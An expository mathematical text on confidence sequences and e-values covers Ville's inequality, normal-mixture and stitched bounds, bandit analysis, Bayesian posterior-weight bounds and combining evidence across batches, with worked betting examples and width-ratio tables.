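To prove the inequality, suppose the gambler plays at most $n$ games and goes home early on reaching $1/\delta$. Going home is equivalent to betting nothing from then on, so the gambler's expected final wealth is still at most 1. Let $p_n$ be the probability of reaching the target within $n$ games. The final wealth is at least $1/\delta$ if the gambler reaches the target and at least 0 otherwise. Therefore

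$$\frac{p_n}{\delta} \le \mathbb{E}[\text{final wealth}] \le 1,$$

and $p_n \le \delta$. This is true for every $n$. As $n$ grows, $p_n$ rises towards the probability of ever reaching the target, which is therefore also at most $\delta$.

A statistician can turn this into a confidence sequence by setting up one game for each candidate value of the mean, with a gambler who bets against that candidate. The game is fair or unfavourable to the gambler if the candidate is the true mean, and otherwise the gambler tends to make money. At each time, the confidence set contains the candidates whose gamblers have less than $1/\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gambler betting against the true mean never reaches $1/\delta$, so the true mean stays in the set at all times.

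### The normal-mixture sequence for a mean

The best-known sequence of this kind requires an assumption about the noise. Suppose the rewards $X_1, X_2, \dots$ have mean $\mu$, and that for some known $\sigma$ and every number $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(X_i-\mu)} \mid \text{history}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Such noise is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Independent normal rewards satisfy the condition with equality. Any rewards between 0 and 1 whose conditional mean does not depend on the history satisfy it with $\sigma = 1/2$, by Hoeffding's lemma.

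Let $S_t = \sum_{i \le t}(X_i - \mu)$, which equals $t(\hat\mu_t - \mu)$, and define

$$L_t(\lambda) = \exp\left(\lambda S_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\sigma^2 t\right).$$

Each new reward multiplies $L_t(\lambda)$ by $e^{\lambda(X_i-\mu) - \lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$. The noise assumption implies that the expected value of this factor is at most 1. So $L_t(\lambda)$ is the wealth of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on the rewards. The gambler bets that they will average more than $\mu$ if $\lambda$ is positive, or less than $\mu$ if it is negative, and bets more when $|\lambda|$ is larger.

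Ville's inequality for a single positive $\lambda$ implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\hat\mu_t - \mu < \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda t} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This yields a lower confidence sequence, but the second term does not shrink as more data arrive. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces that term but increases the first, which makes the bound looser early on.

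The method of mixtures avoids having to choose one $\lambda$. The gambler splits the pound among all values of $\lambda$, in proportion to a normal density with mean 0 and variance $1/(r\sigma^2)$, where $r$ is a positive number chosen in advance. The total wealth is

$$M_t = \int L_t(\lambda)\,\sqrt{\frac{r\sigma^2}{2\pi}}\; e^{-r\sigma^2\lambda^2/2}\, d\lambda.$$

It starts at 1 and is still a supermartingale, because splitting money among unfavourable games cannot produce a favourable one. The exponent in the integral is $\lambda S_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\sigma^2(t+r)$, and completing the square turns it into

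$$\frac{S_t^2}{2\sigma^2(t+r)} - \frac{\sigma^2(t+r)}{2}\left(\lambda - \frac{S_t}{\sigma^2(t+r)}\right)^2.$$

The first term does not involve $\lambda$, so it comes out of the integral. The second gives a normal curve in $\lambda$ with variance $1/(\sigma^2(t+r))$, whose area is $\sqrt{2\pi/(\sigma^2(t+r))}$. Therefore

$$M_t = \sqrt{\frac{r}{t+r}}\,\exp\left(\frac{S_t^2}{2\sigma^2(t+r)}\right).$$

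By Ville's inequality, $M_t$ stays below $1/\delta$ forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. Taking logarithms, solving for $S_t$ and dividing by $t$ gives the normal-mixture confidence sequence:

$$|\hat\mu_t - \mu| < \frac{\sigma}{t}\sqrt{(t+r)\,\ln\frac{t+r}{r\delta^2}} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the sample mean to each end of the interval at time $t$. The interval's width shrinks to zero at the rate $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$. The choice of $r$ determines when the interval is tightest compared with an ordinary one. By Howard and colleagues' formula, this happens at about $8.2r$ observations when $\delta = 0.05$, so an experimenter who expects to stop near 100 observations would use $r = 12$.

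A pessimist can get a slightly better lower bound by splitting the pound among positive values of $\lambda$ only. An appendix to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* derives the result:

$$L_t = \hat\mu_t - \frac{\sigma}{t}\sqrt{2(t+r)\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{2\delta}\sqrt{\frac{t+r}{r}}\right)}.$$

For the editor whose headline got 40 clicks from 100 visitors, $\sigma = 1/2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $r = 15$ give a lower bound of 0.26, compared with 0.28 from Hoeffding's fixed-sample formula. The editor can rely on the 0.26 bound even if they stopped collecting data because the clicks looked good.

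### Stitching

An older idea, stitching, divides time into blocks that double in length, such as observations 1, 2–3, 4–7 and 8–15, and gives each block a share of the permitted error $\delta$. Giving every observation its own share would be wasteful, because the sample mean after 1,001 observations is almost the same as after 1,000.

Within a block, a single value of $\lambda$ works well because the sample size changes by at most a factor of two. The statistician picks the $\lambda$ that suits the middle of the block and uses the simple bound from Ville's inequality. The chance that at least one block's bound fails is at most the sum of the blocks' shares of $\delta$, which is at most $\delta$.

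Howard and colleagues give block $k$, counting from zero, a share proportional to $(k+1)^{-1.4}$. The first block then gets about 32 per cent of $\delta$, the second 12 per cent, and the tenth, which covers observations 512 to 1,023, only 1.3 per cent. After smoothing the pieces into one curve, they obtain a lower bound for noise with $\sigma = 1$:

$$L_t = \hat\mu_t - 1.7\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t) + 0.72\ln(5.2/\delta)}{t}}.$$

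A two-sided interval needs 10.4 in place of 5.2, because it divides $\delta$ between the two ends.

The double logarithm appears because time $t$ falls in roughly block $\log_2 t$. That block's share of the error probability is a power of $1/\log_2 t$, and the bound depends on the logarithm of the share. No confidence sequence for a mean can shrink at a faster rate in general, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the error of a sample mean keeps returning to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\ln t/t}$. The stitched bound shrinks at this rate, so it eventually becomes tighter than the normal mixture. But Howard and colleagues find that the mixture is tighter over about three orders of magnitude in sample size, and they prefer it for most experiments.

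### Why the sampling algorithm does not matter

In a bandit, a confidence sequence remains valid without any knowledge of how the algorithm decided each arm's sample size.

The rewards that arm $a$ would give can again be written in advance as an ordered list. For each $n$, a confidence sequence gives a lower bound $L_n(a)$ computed from the first $n$ entries. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all these bounds are below the arm's true mean. The algorithm cannot change this probability, because the bounds depend only on the list. When the experiment stops, the algorithm has revealed the first $N(a)$ entries, and the analyst uses $L_{N(a)}(a)$. If all the bounds are correct, so is this one, even if $N(a)$ depends on the rewards of every arm and on the experimenter's decision to stop.

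The argument fails for fixed-sample bounds because they are only correct for each $n$ separately, and an algorithm can make some values of $N(a)$ more likely when the bound at those values is wrong. The algorithm that abandons a normal arm after an extreme first reward does this. Even with that algorithm, a 95 per cent confidence sequence excludes the true mean at most 5 per cent of the time. The argument also doesn't require sample means to become approximately normal, so it covers unstable algorithms such as MOSS.

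The gambling argument leads to the same conclusion without an imaginary list. A gambler who bets on arm $a$ sits out every round in which the algorithm picks another arm, so the gambler's wealth changes only when $N(a)$ does. The games stay fair or unfavourable as long as the algorithm picks each arm before seeing the reward, and the reward satisfies the noise assumption given the history. A log that leaves out some rewards because of their values violates this condition. If a website loses the records of visitors who left in frustration, no confidence sequence computed from the remaining records can correct for the missing ones.

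With $k$ arms, an analyst can give each arm an error probability of $\delta/k$. The two-sided normal mixture then yields the penalty

$$b(a) = \frac{\sigma}{N(a)}\sqrt{(N(a)+r)\,\ln\frac{k^2(N(a)+r)}{r\delta^2}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every arm's estimate is within its penalty of the true value at all times, so the proof that a pessimist loses at most twice the best arm's penalty applies at every moment, under any algorithm and stopping rule. In the earlier example with three tied arms, this penalty would reduce the pessimist's chance of acting on a false bound from about 9 per cent to at most 5 per cent. But the guarantee is useful only if the best arm's penalty is small, which still requires the algorithm to have pulled that arm often.

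### The posterior weight of the true hypothesis

The same method works for hypotheses that are more complicated than a single mean. Suppose an observer gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior weight $w_0(h)$, with the weights adding up to 1, and updates these by Bayes' rule. After data $z_1, \dots, z_t$, the posterior weight is

$$w_t(h) = \frac{w_0(h)\,P_h(z_1,\dots,z_t)}{\sum_g w_0(g)\,P_g(z_1,\dots,z_t)}.$$

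Let $h^*$ be the true hypothesis, and suppose its prior weight is positive. Dividing its prior weight by its posterior weight gives

$$\frac{w_0(h^*)}{w_t(h^*)} = \sum_g w_0(g)\,\frac{P_g(z_1,\dots,z_t)}{P_{h^*}(z_1,\dots,z_t)}.$$

Each fraction on the right is a likelihood ratio, which compares how well a rival $g$ and the truth predicted the data. A new observation $z$ multiplies it by $P_g(z \mid \text{history})/P_{h^*}(z \mid \text{history})$. Because $z$ really comes from $P_{h^*}$, the expected value of this factor is

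$$\sum_z P_{h^*}(z \mid \text{history})\,\frac{P_g(z \mid \text{history})}{P_{h^*}(z \mid \text{history})} \le 1,$$

where the sum runs over the values of $z$ that are possible under $h^*$. So each likelihood ratio is the wealth of a gambler who bets on $g$ in a game that is at best fair. The weighted sum starts at 1, and Ville's inequality keeps it below $1/\delta$ forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. This means that

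$$P\big(w_t(h^*) > \delta\, w_0(h^*) \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 10 per cent and $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its posterior weight never falls to 0.5 per cent. The hypotheses with $w_t(h) > \delta\,w_0(h)$ therefore form a confidence sequence. The data need not be independent. If an algorithm chooses actions based on earlier data, the probability of each choice given the history is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels out of the ratio.

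Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) prove this result in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* and extend it to continuous parameters, with densities in place of weights. Any prior fixed before the data arrive gives valid coverage if it has positive weight everywhere, even if it doesn't reflect anyone's beliefs, though a poor choice makes the sets wider. In their simulated poll of 1,000 voters, of whom 650 preferred one candidate, a typical run with a uniform prior could stop with confidence after 123 calls.

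*Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses a running estimate instead of a prior. Before each observation, the statistician fits an estimate to the earlier data, then computes the likelihood ratio of that estimate to the candidate hypothesis on the new observation. The estimate cannot depend on the new observation, so Ville's inequality still applies.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the posterior bound to limit the risk from an AI system's actions. Their system uses many theories of the world, each with its own estimate of the chance that an action causes harm. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Because the combined weight is never more than 1, if $\alpha$ is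 less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, the system keeps the true theory at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. While the true theory is kept, the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is at least the true chance of harm.

This can be very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a ten-armed bandit that explodes when a reward exceeds a threshold. The system blocked almost every action and earned little reward when $\alpha$ was close to 0, but it blocked few actions and the bandit often exploded when $\alpha$ was close to 1. In practice nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, so nobody can be sure that a given $\alpha$ is small enough. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* also relies on a positive prior weight for the truth.

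The data also cannot separate theories that predict the same observations. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records it. The ratio of their weights stays constant while the sensor works. With a small enough $\alpha$, the system is likely to keep both theories, so it can still treat a first attempt to tamper with the sensor as harmful.

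### History

Jean Ville published his inequality in 1939, in a critical study of the foundations of probability. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which monitors a likelihood ratio and stops when it crosses a threshold. Howard and colleagues note that inverting Wald's test for a normal mean gives the bound with a single $\lambda$, whose width does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

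Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967, and Robbins and David Siegmund developed the method of mixtures over the following years. In 1976 Tze Leung Lai, who later introduced the stability condition for bandits with Wei, extended the method to the parameters of exponential families, a broad class of distributions. In the 1980s Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull proposed a related idea, "repeated confidence intervals", for medical trials with a limited number of looks at the data.

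Interest revived in the 2010s, largely because of bandits and website experiments. Bandit researchers needed bounds valid at all times to decide when they had found the best arm. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh proposed "always valid" inference for companies that monitor their experiments continuously, and a commercial testing platform adopted a mixture method. According to Howard and colleagues, the approximations behind that method lacked rigorous justification.

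Most early work on mixtures assumed a particular family of distributions. In a paper first released in 2018, Howard and colleagues replaced this assumption with general conditions on the noise, such as known limits on the rewards. They also covered means that change over time and noise whose variance must be estimated. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) adapted the gambler's bets to the data as they arrive. By 2025, Ramdas reported that Amazon, Netflix, Adobe and Microsoft were using such methods in public-facing software.

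### When the noise assumption is wrong

A confidence sequence is valid under any stopping rule, but not for every reward distribution. The normal mixture requires a known $\sigma$, and people often substitute the standard deviation of the data so far. Howard and colleagues tested this substitution in 1,000 simulated experiments for each of three reward distributions. It kept the error rate below 5 per cent for fair coin flips, but not when the reward was 1 with a probability of 1 per cent and 0 otherwise.

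With such rare rewards, there is about a 61 per cent chance that the first 50 are all 0. The estimated standard deviation is then also 0, and the interval is much too narrow. The shortcut failed again when rewards were usually −1.408 or 1 but equalled 20 in 1 per cent of cases. The true mean was close to 0, but the rewards averaged about −0.2 until the first reward of 20 appeared.

For rewards within known limits, an empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence solves this problem. Its width depends mainly on the observed variance, with an allowance for rare values within those limits. It kept the error rate below 5 per cent in all three simulations.

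If the limits are unknown, Waudby-Smith and colleagues offer an asymptotic confidence sequence, which uses the estimated standard deviation in the normal-mixture formula. They prove that its width approaches that of an exact confidence sequence as data accumulate, if the rewards are independent draws from one distribution whose tails are not too heavy. It has no guarantee for small samples, so an experimenter should not start monitoring too early.

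If the true mean drifts, Howard and colleagues' sequences cover the average of the means so far rather than the current mean. A developer whose users change over a year would get a valid lower bound on the year's average satisfaction, even if current satisfaction is well below that bound. The highest lower bound so far is also no longer valid under drift, because earlier bounds apply to earlier averages.

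### Searching over many options

Protection against repeated looks at the data does not protect against searching through many options. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) treats these as separate guarantees. In its example, a school district measures 20 outcomes of a reading app and reports only the most impressive interval, which no longer has its stated coverage.

Using several confidence sequences at once also raises the chance that at least one is wrong. If the district tracked 20 independent outcomes with a separate 95 per cent sequence for each, the chance that at least one was ever wrong could be as high as 64 per cent. Dividing $\delta$ among the options, as with the arms of a bandit, fixes this when the options are listed in advance, but a learner that searches an infinite class of policies needs a correction based on how varied those policies are.

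## E-values and optional continuation

The betting method that rules out candidate means in a confidence sequence can also test a single claim. Suppose a developer hopes to replace a policy that completes half its tasks, but a sceptic claims that the new policy succeeds at most half the time. The developer starts with £1 and bets against the claim each time the new policy attempts a task. Each success multiplies the developer's wealth by 1.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5.

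If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its multiplier averages $1.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + p$. If the sceptic is right, this is at most 1, so the developer cannot expect to make money. £1 becomes about £8.50 ($1.5^7 \times 0.5$) after seven successes and one failure, and about £28.80 after ten successes and one failure. By Ville's inequality, the developer has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20 if the claim is true, so ten successes and one failure are enough to reject it at a 5 per cent error rate.

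The developer's wealth after any planned number of attempts is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis being tested is true. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, point out that statisticians used e-values for most of a century before anyone named them.

### How e-values differ from p-values

A p-value is defined by a bound on a probability rather than on an average. If the hypothesis is true, the p-value is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Small p-values are evidence against the hypothesis, as are large e-values.

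The reciprocal of an e-value is always a valid p-value, but the reverse doesn't hold, because the reciprocal of a p-value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 has an infinite mean. One valid conversion is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which has a mean of exactly 1 for such a p-value. It turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of only 2.2, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 0.000625.

A p-value also depends on what the experimenter would have done if the data had been different. Ramdas and Wang give an example with eight attempts, of which only the third fails. The p-value for a 50 per cent success rate is 0.035 if the plan was to make eight attempts, and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five successes in a row. Someone who inherits the data without the plan cannot tell which is right. The developer's wealth is £8.50 under both plans. Its reciprocal, 0.12, is larger than either p-value, so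 someone who knows the plan gets stronger evidence from the p-value.

E-values also let an analyst choose the error rate after seeing the data. Scientists often report the strictest level that their p-value passes, such as 5 or 1 per cent. Suppose a false claim causes a loss of 20 at the 5 per cent level and 100 at the 1 per cent level, so that testing a true hypothesis at either level alone gives an average loss of 1. By Ramdas and Wang's formula, choosing the level afterwards raises the average loss to 1.8. If the analyst instead requires an e-value of 20 for the first claim and 100 for the second, the average loss is at most 1, because the loss never exceeds the e-value, which itself averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true.

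### Likelihood ratios and Bayes factors

The developer's bet is a likelihood ratio comparing a policy that succeeds 75 per cent of the time with one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. It equals $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$ for a success and $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ for a failure. When a hypothesis specifies a single distribution for the data, every likelihood ratio against it is an e-value, and every e-value is no larger than some likelihood ratio.

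But the sceptic's claim covers every success rate up to one half, and a likelihood ratio against one of these rates may not be valid for the others. If the developer compared 75 per cent with 40 per cent, a success would multiply wealth by 1.875 and a failure by 0.42. With a policy that succeeds exactly half the time, the developer's wealth would then grow by about 15 per cent per attempt on average, even though the sceptic's claim is true.

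Bayes factors have a similar problem. A Bayes factor averages the probability of the data over a prior for each hypothesis, then divides one average by the other. Suppose the prior is uniform from 0 to 0.5 under the claim and uniform from 0.5 to 1 under the alternative. The average chance of success is then 25 per cent under the claim and 75 per cent under the alternative, so a single success gives a Bayes factor of 3 and a failure gives 1/3. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, the Bayes factor averages 1.67, which is too high for an e-value.

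*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) explains that a Bayes factor is valid on average over the prior for the hypothesis under test, but not necessarily for every distribution the hypothesis allows. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) proves that priors that solve this problem exist under very general conditions. In this example, putting all the claim's prior weight on a 50 per cent success rate gives multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, which are the developer's original bet.

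### E-processes

A statistic that is an e-value at every fixed sample size may not be one when the experimenter uses the data to decide when to stop. Suppose the statistic equals 2 if the latest toss of a fair coin is heads and 0 if it is tails. Its expected value is 1 after any fixed number of tosses, but an experimenter who stops at the first head always reports 2.

An e-process is a running statistic that is an e-value at every stopping time. The developer's wealth is an e-process because choosing when to leave a fair or unfavourable game cannot make it profitable. Polson and colleagues reserve the term for supermartingales, such as this wealth. Ramdas and Wang define it more broadly to include statistics that are not supermartingales, which some complicated hypotheses require.

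Grünwald and colleagues distinguish optional stopping, which means ending a batch of data partway through, from optional continuation, which means deciding after one batch whether to collect another. Optional continuation requires only a valid e-value for each complete batch, while optional stopping requires an e-process.

### Turning bets into a confidence sequence

The developer can also play a separate game for every $m$ between 0 and 1, betting against the claim that the policy's success rate is at most $m$. In game $m$, a success multiplies the wealth by $2-m$ and a failure multiplies it by $1-m$. When $m = 0.5$, this is the original bet. If the true success rate is at most $m$, the multiplier averages at most 1.

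Wealth exceeds £20 in every game with $m$ below 0.36 after seven successes and one failure, and in every game with $m$ below 0.54 after ten successes and one failure. These cut-offs form a 95 per cent lower confidence sequence, so a pessimist can value the policy at 0.36 and later at 0.54. Hoeffding's formula gives 0.44 and 0.54, but each of those bounds holds only for a sample size fixed in advance.

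The method works for any rewards $X_i$ between 0 and 1 whose mean, given the history, is always the same. The wealth in the game against mean $m$ is

$$M_t(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(m)(X_i-m)\big).$$

As before, the sign of $\lambda_i(m)$ gives the direction of the bet. The gambler can now change $\lambda_i(m)$ from one reward to the next, as long as they choose it before seeing $X_i$. Keeping $\lambda_i(m)$ between $-1/(1-m)$ and $1/m$ prevents wealth from becoming negative. For a two-sided interval, the gambler puts half the initial pound on each direction. The confidence set again contains every $m$ for which the gambler's total wealth is less than $1/\delta$.

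*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, proves that every exactly fair game against a given mean has this form. Hoeffding-style bounds instead use the multiplier $e^{\lambda(X-m)-\lambda^2/8}$, which averages less than 1 even when the mean is $m$. The gambler therefore loses money needlessly and takes longer to rule out false values.

The difference is greatest when rewards vary little. Suppose every reward is 0.6 and the gambler wants to rule out a mean of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the betting multiplier is 1.1, and wealth passes £20 after 32 rewards. With the Hoeffding multiplier, the best fixed $\lambda$ is 0.4, and wealth passes £20 only after 150 rewards.

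### How much to bet

Any choice of $\lambda_i(m)$ made before the reward arrives gives valid coverage, but poor choices give wide intervals. Suppose the new policy really succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so the sceptic is wrong. If the developer's bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure, that wealth will still almost certainly shrink towards zero in the long run, because the bet is profitable only if the success rate is above 63 per cent. Low wealth is therefore not evidence that the sceptic is right.

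Because wealth is a product, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. Ramdas gives an approximate formula for the bet that maximises this average:

$$\lambda_t(m) = \frac{\hat\mu-m}{\hat\sigma^2+(\hat\mu-m)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the rewards before time $t$. When $m = 0.5$ and these estimates match a policy with a 75 per cent success rate, the formula gives $\lambda = 1$, the developer's original bet. For a 60 per cent success rate it gives 0.4, so a success multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a failure by 0.8. Wealth then grows by about 2 per cent per attempt in the long run and takes about 150 attempts to reach £20.

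A gambler could instead choose bets for the least favourable alternative. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) derives the e-values with the highest worst-case growth rate.

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) shows that the classical Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting. According to Ramdas, for independent draws from one distribution, a well-chosen betting interval eventually becomes at least as narrow as Bernstein's, up to smaller terms, even though only Bernstein's requires the true standard deviation $\sigma$. The half-width of Bernstein's interval is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ in large samples. Setting $\sigma = 1/2$, the largest possible value, gives the half-width of Hoeffding's interval.

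In one simulation in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, rewards averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. In large samples, Bernstein's formula makes the interval for such rewards about one seventh as wide as Hoeffding's. In the simulation, the betting intervals were narrower than both the Hoeffding and the empirical-Bernstein intervals. For fair coin flips, which have the largest possible variance, the betting intervals were only about as narrow as the other two.

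### Why evidence from successive batches multiplies

Suppose the developer's funding runs out after seven successes and one failure, when the bet is worth £8.50, an e-value of about 8.5. Another team finds this promising and makes three more attempts, which all succeed. Its own e-value is $1.5^3 = 3.375$. Neither e-value reaches 20, but their product is 28.8, the same e-value one developer would have had after making all eleven attempts.

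This works even though the second batch exists only because the first went well. Let $E_1$ be the first e-value, and let $E_2$ be a second one with an average of at most 1 given everything in the first batch. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[E_1E_2] = \mathbb{E}\big[E_1\,\mathbb{E}[E_2\mid\text{first batch}]\big] \le \mathbb{E}[E_1] \le 1.$$

If the first batch is discouraging and nobody collects a second, $E_2$ is 1. The same argument can be repeated for any number of batches. Each new team may use the earlier results to choose its sample size and its bets, as long as it makes these choices before its own data arrive.

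The product of e-values is valid even if nobody knows the rule for deciding whether to collect more data. In an example from Grünwald and colleagues, researchers collect a second sample after a p-value of 0.02 and cannot say whether they would have done so after 0.04. Standard methods for combining independent p-values are not guaranteed to be valid in this case, because the number of p-values depends on earlier results.

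E-values let a scientist collect more data after narrowly failing to reject the null hypothesis, but the e-value at that point may be below its starting value of 1. Ramdas and Wang describe a scientist who plans to toss a coin 280 times, expecting it to land heads 60 per cent of the time if it is unfair. The scientist needs 154 heads to reject fairness at the 5 per cent level. With 153 heads, the significance test has used up its permitted error, whereas a scientist using the likelihood ratio as an e-value could keep tossing. However, the likelihood ratio of a 60 per cent coin to a fair one would be only 0.64.

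More than 30 years ago, medical statisticians developed a similar freedom by designing trials whose later stages researchers can change after seeing earlier results. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, prove that the two approaches are formally equivalent. The developer's £8.50 corresponds to allowing the second team a false alarm rate of $0.05 \times 8.54$, or about 43 per cent. The second team could therefore reject the claim if its first two attempts both succeed, since this happens at most 25 per cent of the time when the claim is true. With the original bets, two successes would bring the total to only £19.20.

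If either attempt in this faster test fails, wealth falls to zero and no later batch can restore it. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) points out that an e-value designed to maximise the chance of rejection at a fixed time has this defect. Teams can agree in advance to replace each e-value $E$ with $(1+E)/2$, so that no batch can reduce the accumulated evidence by more than half. In the developer's example, doing this for the second batch would reduce the total from £28.80 to £18.70.

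Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, use e-processes to choose settings, such as the prompt or the confidence threshold for acting, for trained AI models. For each setting, they test the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds a tolerated level. Developers can use the evidence so far to decide which setting to test next, so they need fewer labelled examples.

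### Averaging when the data overlap

The product of two e-values from the same data may not be an e-value. For example, a fair £1 bet on a coin toss pays £2 for heads and nothing for tails. If two analysts make this bet on the same toss and multiply their results, the product is 4 or 0, with an average of 2, which exceeds the maximum of 1 allowed for an e-value under the null hypothesis.

The average of several e-values is an e-value however they depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values:

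$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{E_1+\dots+E_K}{K}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[E_1]+\dots+\mathbb{E}[E_K]}{K} \le 1.$$

Unequal weights also work if the analyst fixes them in advance and they add to 1. The normal-mixture sequence relies on this when it splits the gambler's pound among different values of $\lambda$. Each e-process combined this way must also remain valid given all the information that affects the decision to stop.

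Averaging e-values is safe when evaluators share test questions or when an analyst tries several bets on one data set. If five evaluators obtain e-values of 120, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 24, which still passes the threshold. *E-values* (2019) recommends averaging before converting to a p-value, because converting first adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of e-values.

Multiplying e-values is better than averaging them when the batches are independent. *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) notes that if every e-value is at least 1, no other valid rule for combining independent e-values gives a larger result. Averaging the two teams' e-values of 8.5 and 3.375 gives only 6.0.

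### What breaks the guarantee

A gambler who sees each result before betting can multiply wealth by 1.5 every time, reaching £25.60 after eight attempts whatever the results. A subtler version of this mistake is to tune the bet on the whole batch. For seven successes and one failure, the best $\lambda$ in hindsight is 1.5, which gives £12.60 instead of £8.50, but the £12.60 is not an e-value. The analyst can instead tune the bet on earlier attempts or on a separate part of the data.

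Reporting the highest wealth so far is another way of betting in hindsight. If the developer reaches £28.80 and the next attempt fails, wealth falls to £14.40. The rejection at £20 still stands, but a developer who kept betting must start the next batch with £14.40, not £28.80.

Discarding bad runs also invalidates the result. If a policy succeeds half the time and a developer makes two attempts but reports only the better one, the reported multiplier averages 1.25. Ramdas and Wang therefore require the product to include the e-value of every batch that someone decides to run, even if it is below 1.

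All the e-values in a product must also test the same hypothesis. If one batch tests whether the policy succeeds at most half the time on coding tasks and the next tests the same claim for writing tasks, a large product is evidence only that at least one of the claims is false. A developer who searches 20 types of task for the largest e-value needs a threshold of 400, because the 5 per cent error rate is split across 20 claims. Or the developer can pick the most promising type of task and test it on fresh data, starting again with a stake of £1.

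A confidence sequence lets the developer change the success rate in the claim afterwards, because it runs a separate game for every rate from the start. After ten successes and one failure, the developer may ask whether the policy succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time. The wealth in that game is $1.4^{10} \times 0.4 \approx 11.6$ pounds, which is not enough to rule out 60 per cent.

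## What validity at every time costs

A confidence sequence is wider than a fixed-sample confidence interval because it has to be valid at every sample size simultaneously. The width ratio is the width of the confidence sequence divided by the width of the fixed-sample interval at the same sample size and confidence level. If the ratio is 1.5, a pessimist who wants to be able to stop at any time must subtract a penalty 50% larger than the fixed-sample penalty.

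### Width ratios for the normal mixture

When rewards have a variance of 1, an ordinary 95 per cent interval extends $1.96/\sqrt t$ on each side of the sample mean. Dividing the normal-mixture formula by this gives a width ratio of

$$\frac{1}{1.96}\sqrt{\frac{t+r}{t}\,\ln\frac{t+r}{r\delta^2}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and the tuning constant $r$ set to 100, the results are as follows:

| Observations | Half-width, ordinary interval | Half-width, normal mixture | Width ratio | Observations the mixture needs to match the ordinary interval |
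|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 1.87 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 0.0620 | 0.0961 | 1.55 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0327 | 1.67 | 30,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 0.0114 | 1.83 | 370,000 |

So reaching a given precision takes between 2.5 and 3.7 times as much data. An experimenter may not need all of it, because a large effect becomes clear before the interval is that narrow, and the confidence sequence is still valid if they stop then.

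Part of this extra width has nothing to do with stopping. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) gives two reasons why confidence sequences are wide. They allow unlimited looks, and most of them are exact at every sample size, whereas the ordinary interval relies on the sample mean being approximately normal. An experimenter who knows only that the noise is sub-Gaussian, and wants an exact interval at one planned sample size, would have to replace 1.96 with $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)} = 2.72$. Compared with that interval, the mixture's ratios in the table fall to 1.35, 1.12, 1.21 and 1.32.

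The ratio depends on $t$ and $r$ only through $x = t/r$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$x = \ln\frac{1+x}{\delta^2}.$$

The solution for $\delta = 0.05$ is the familiar $x \approx 8.2$, where the ratio reaches its lowest value, $\sqrt{1+x}/1.96 \approx 1.55$. Changing $r$ moves this cheapest point to a different sample size but can't lower it:

| Tuning constant $r$ | Ratio at 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 | At 100,000 |
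|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| 1,200 | 4.53 | 1.94 | 1.55 | 1.66 |

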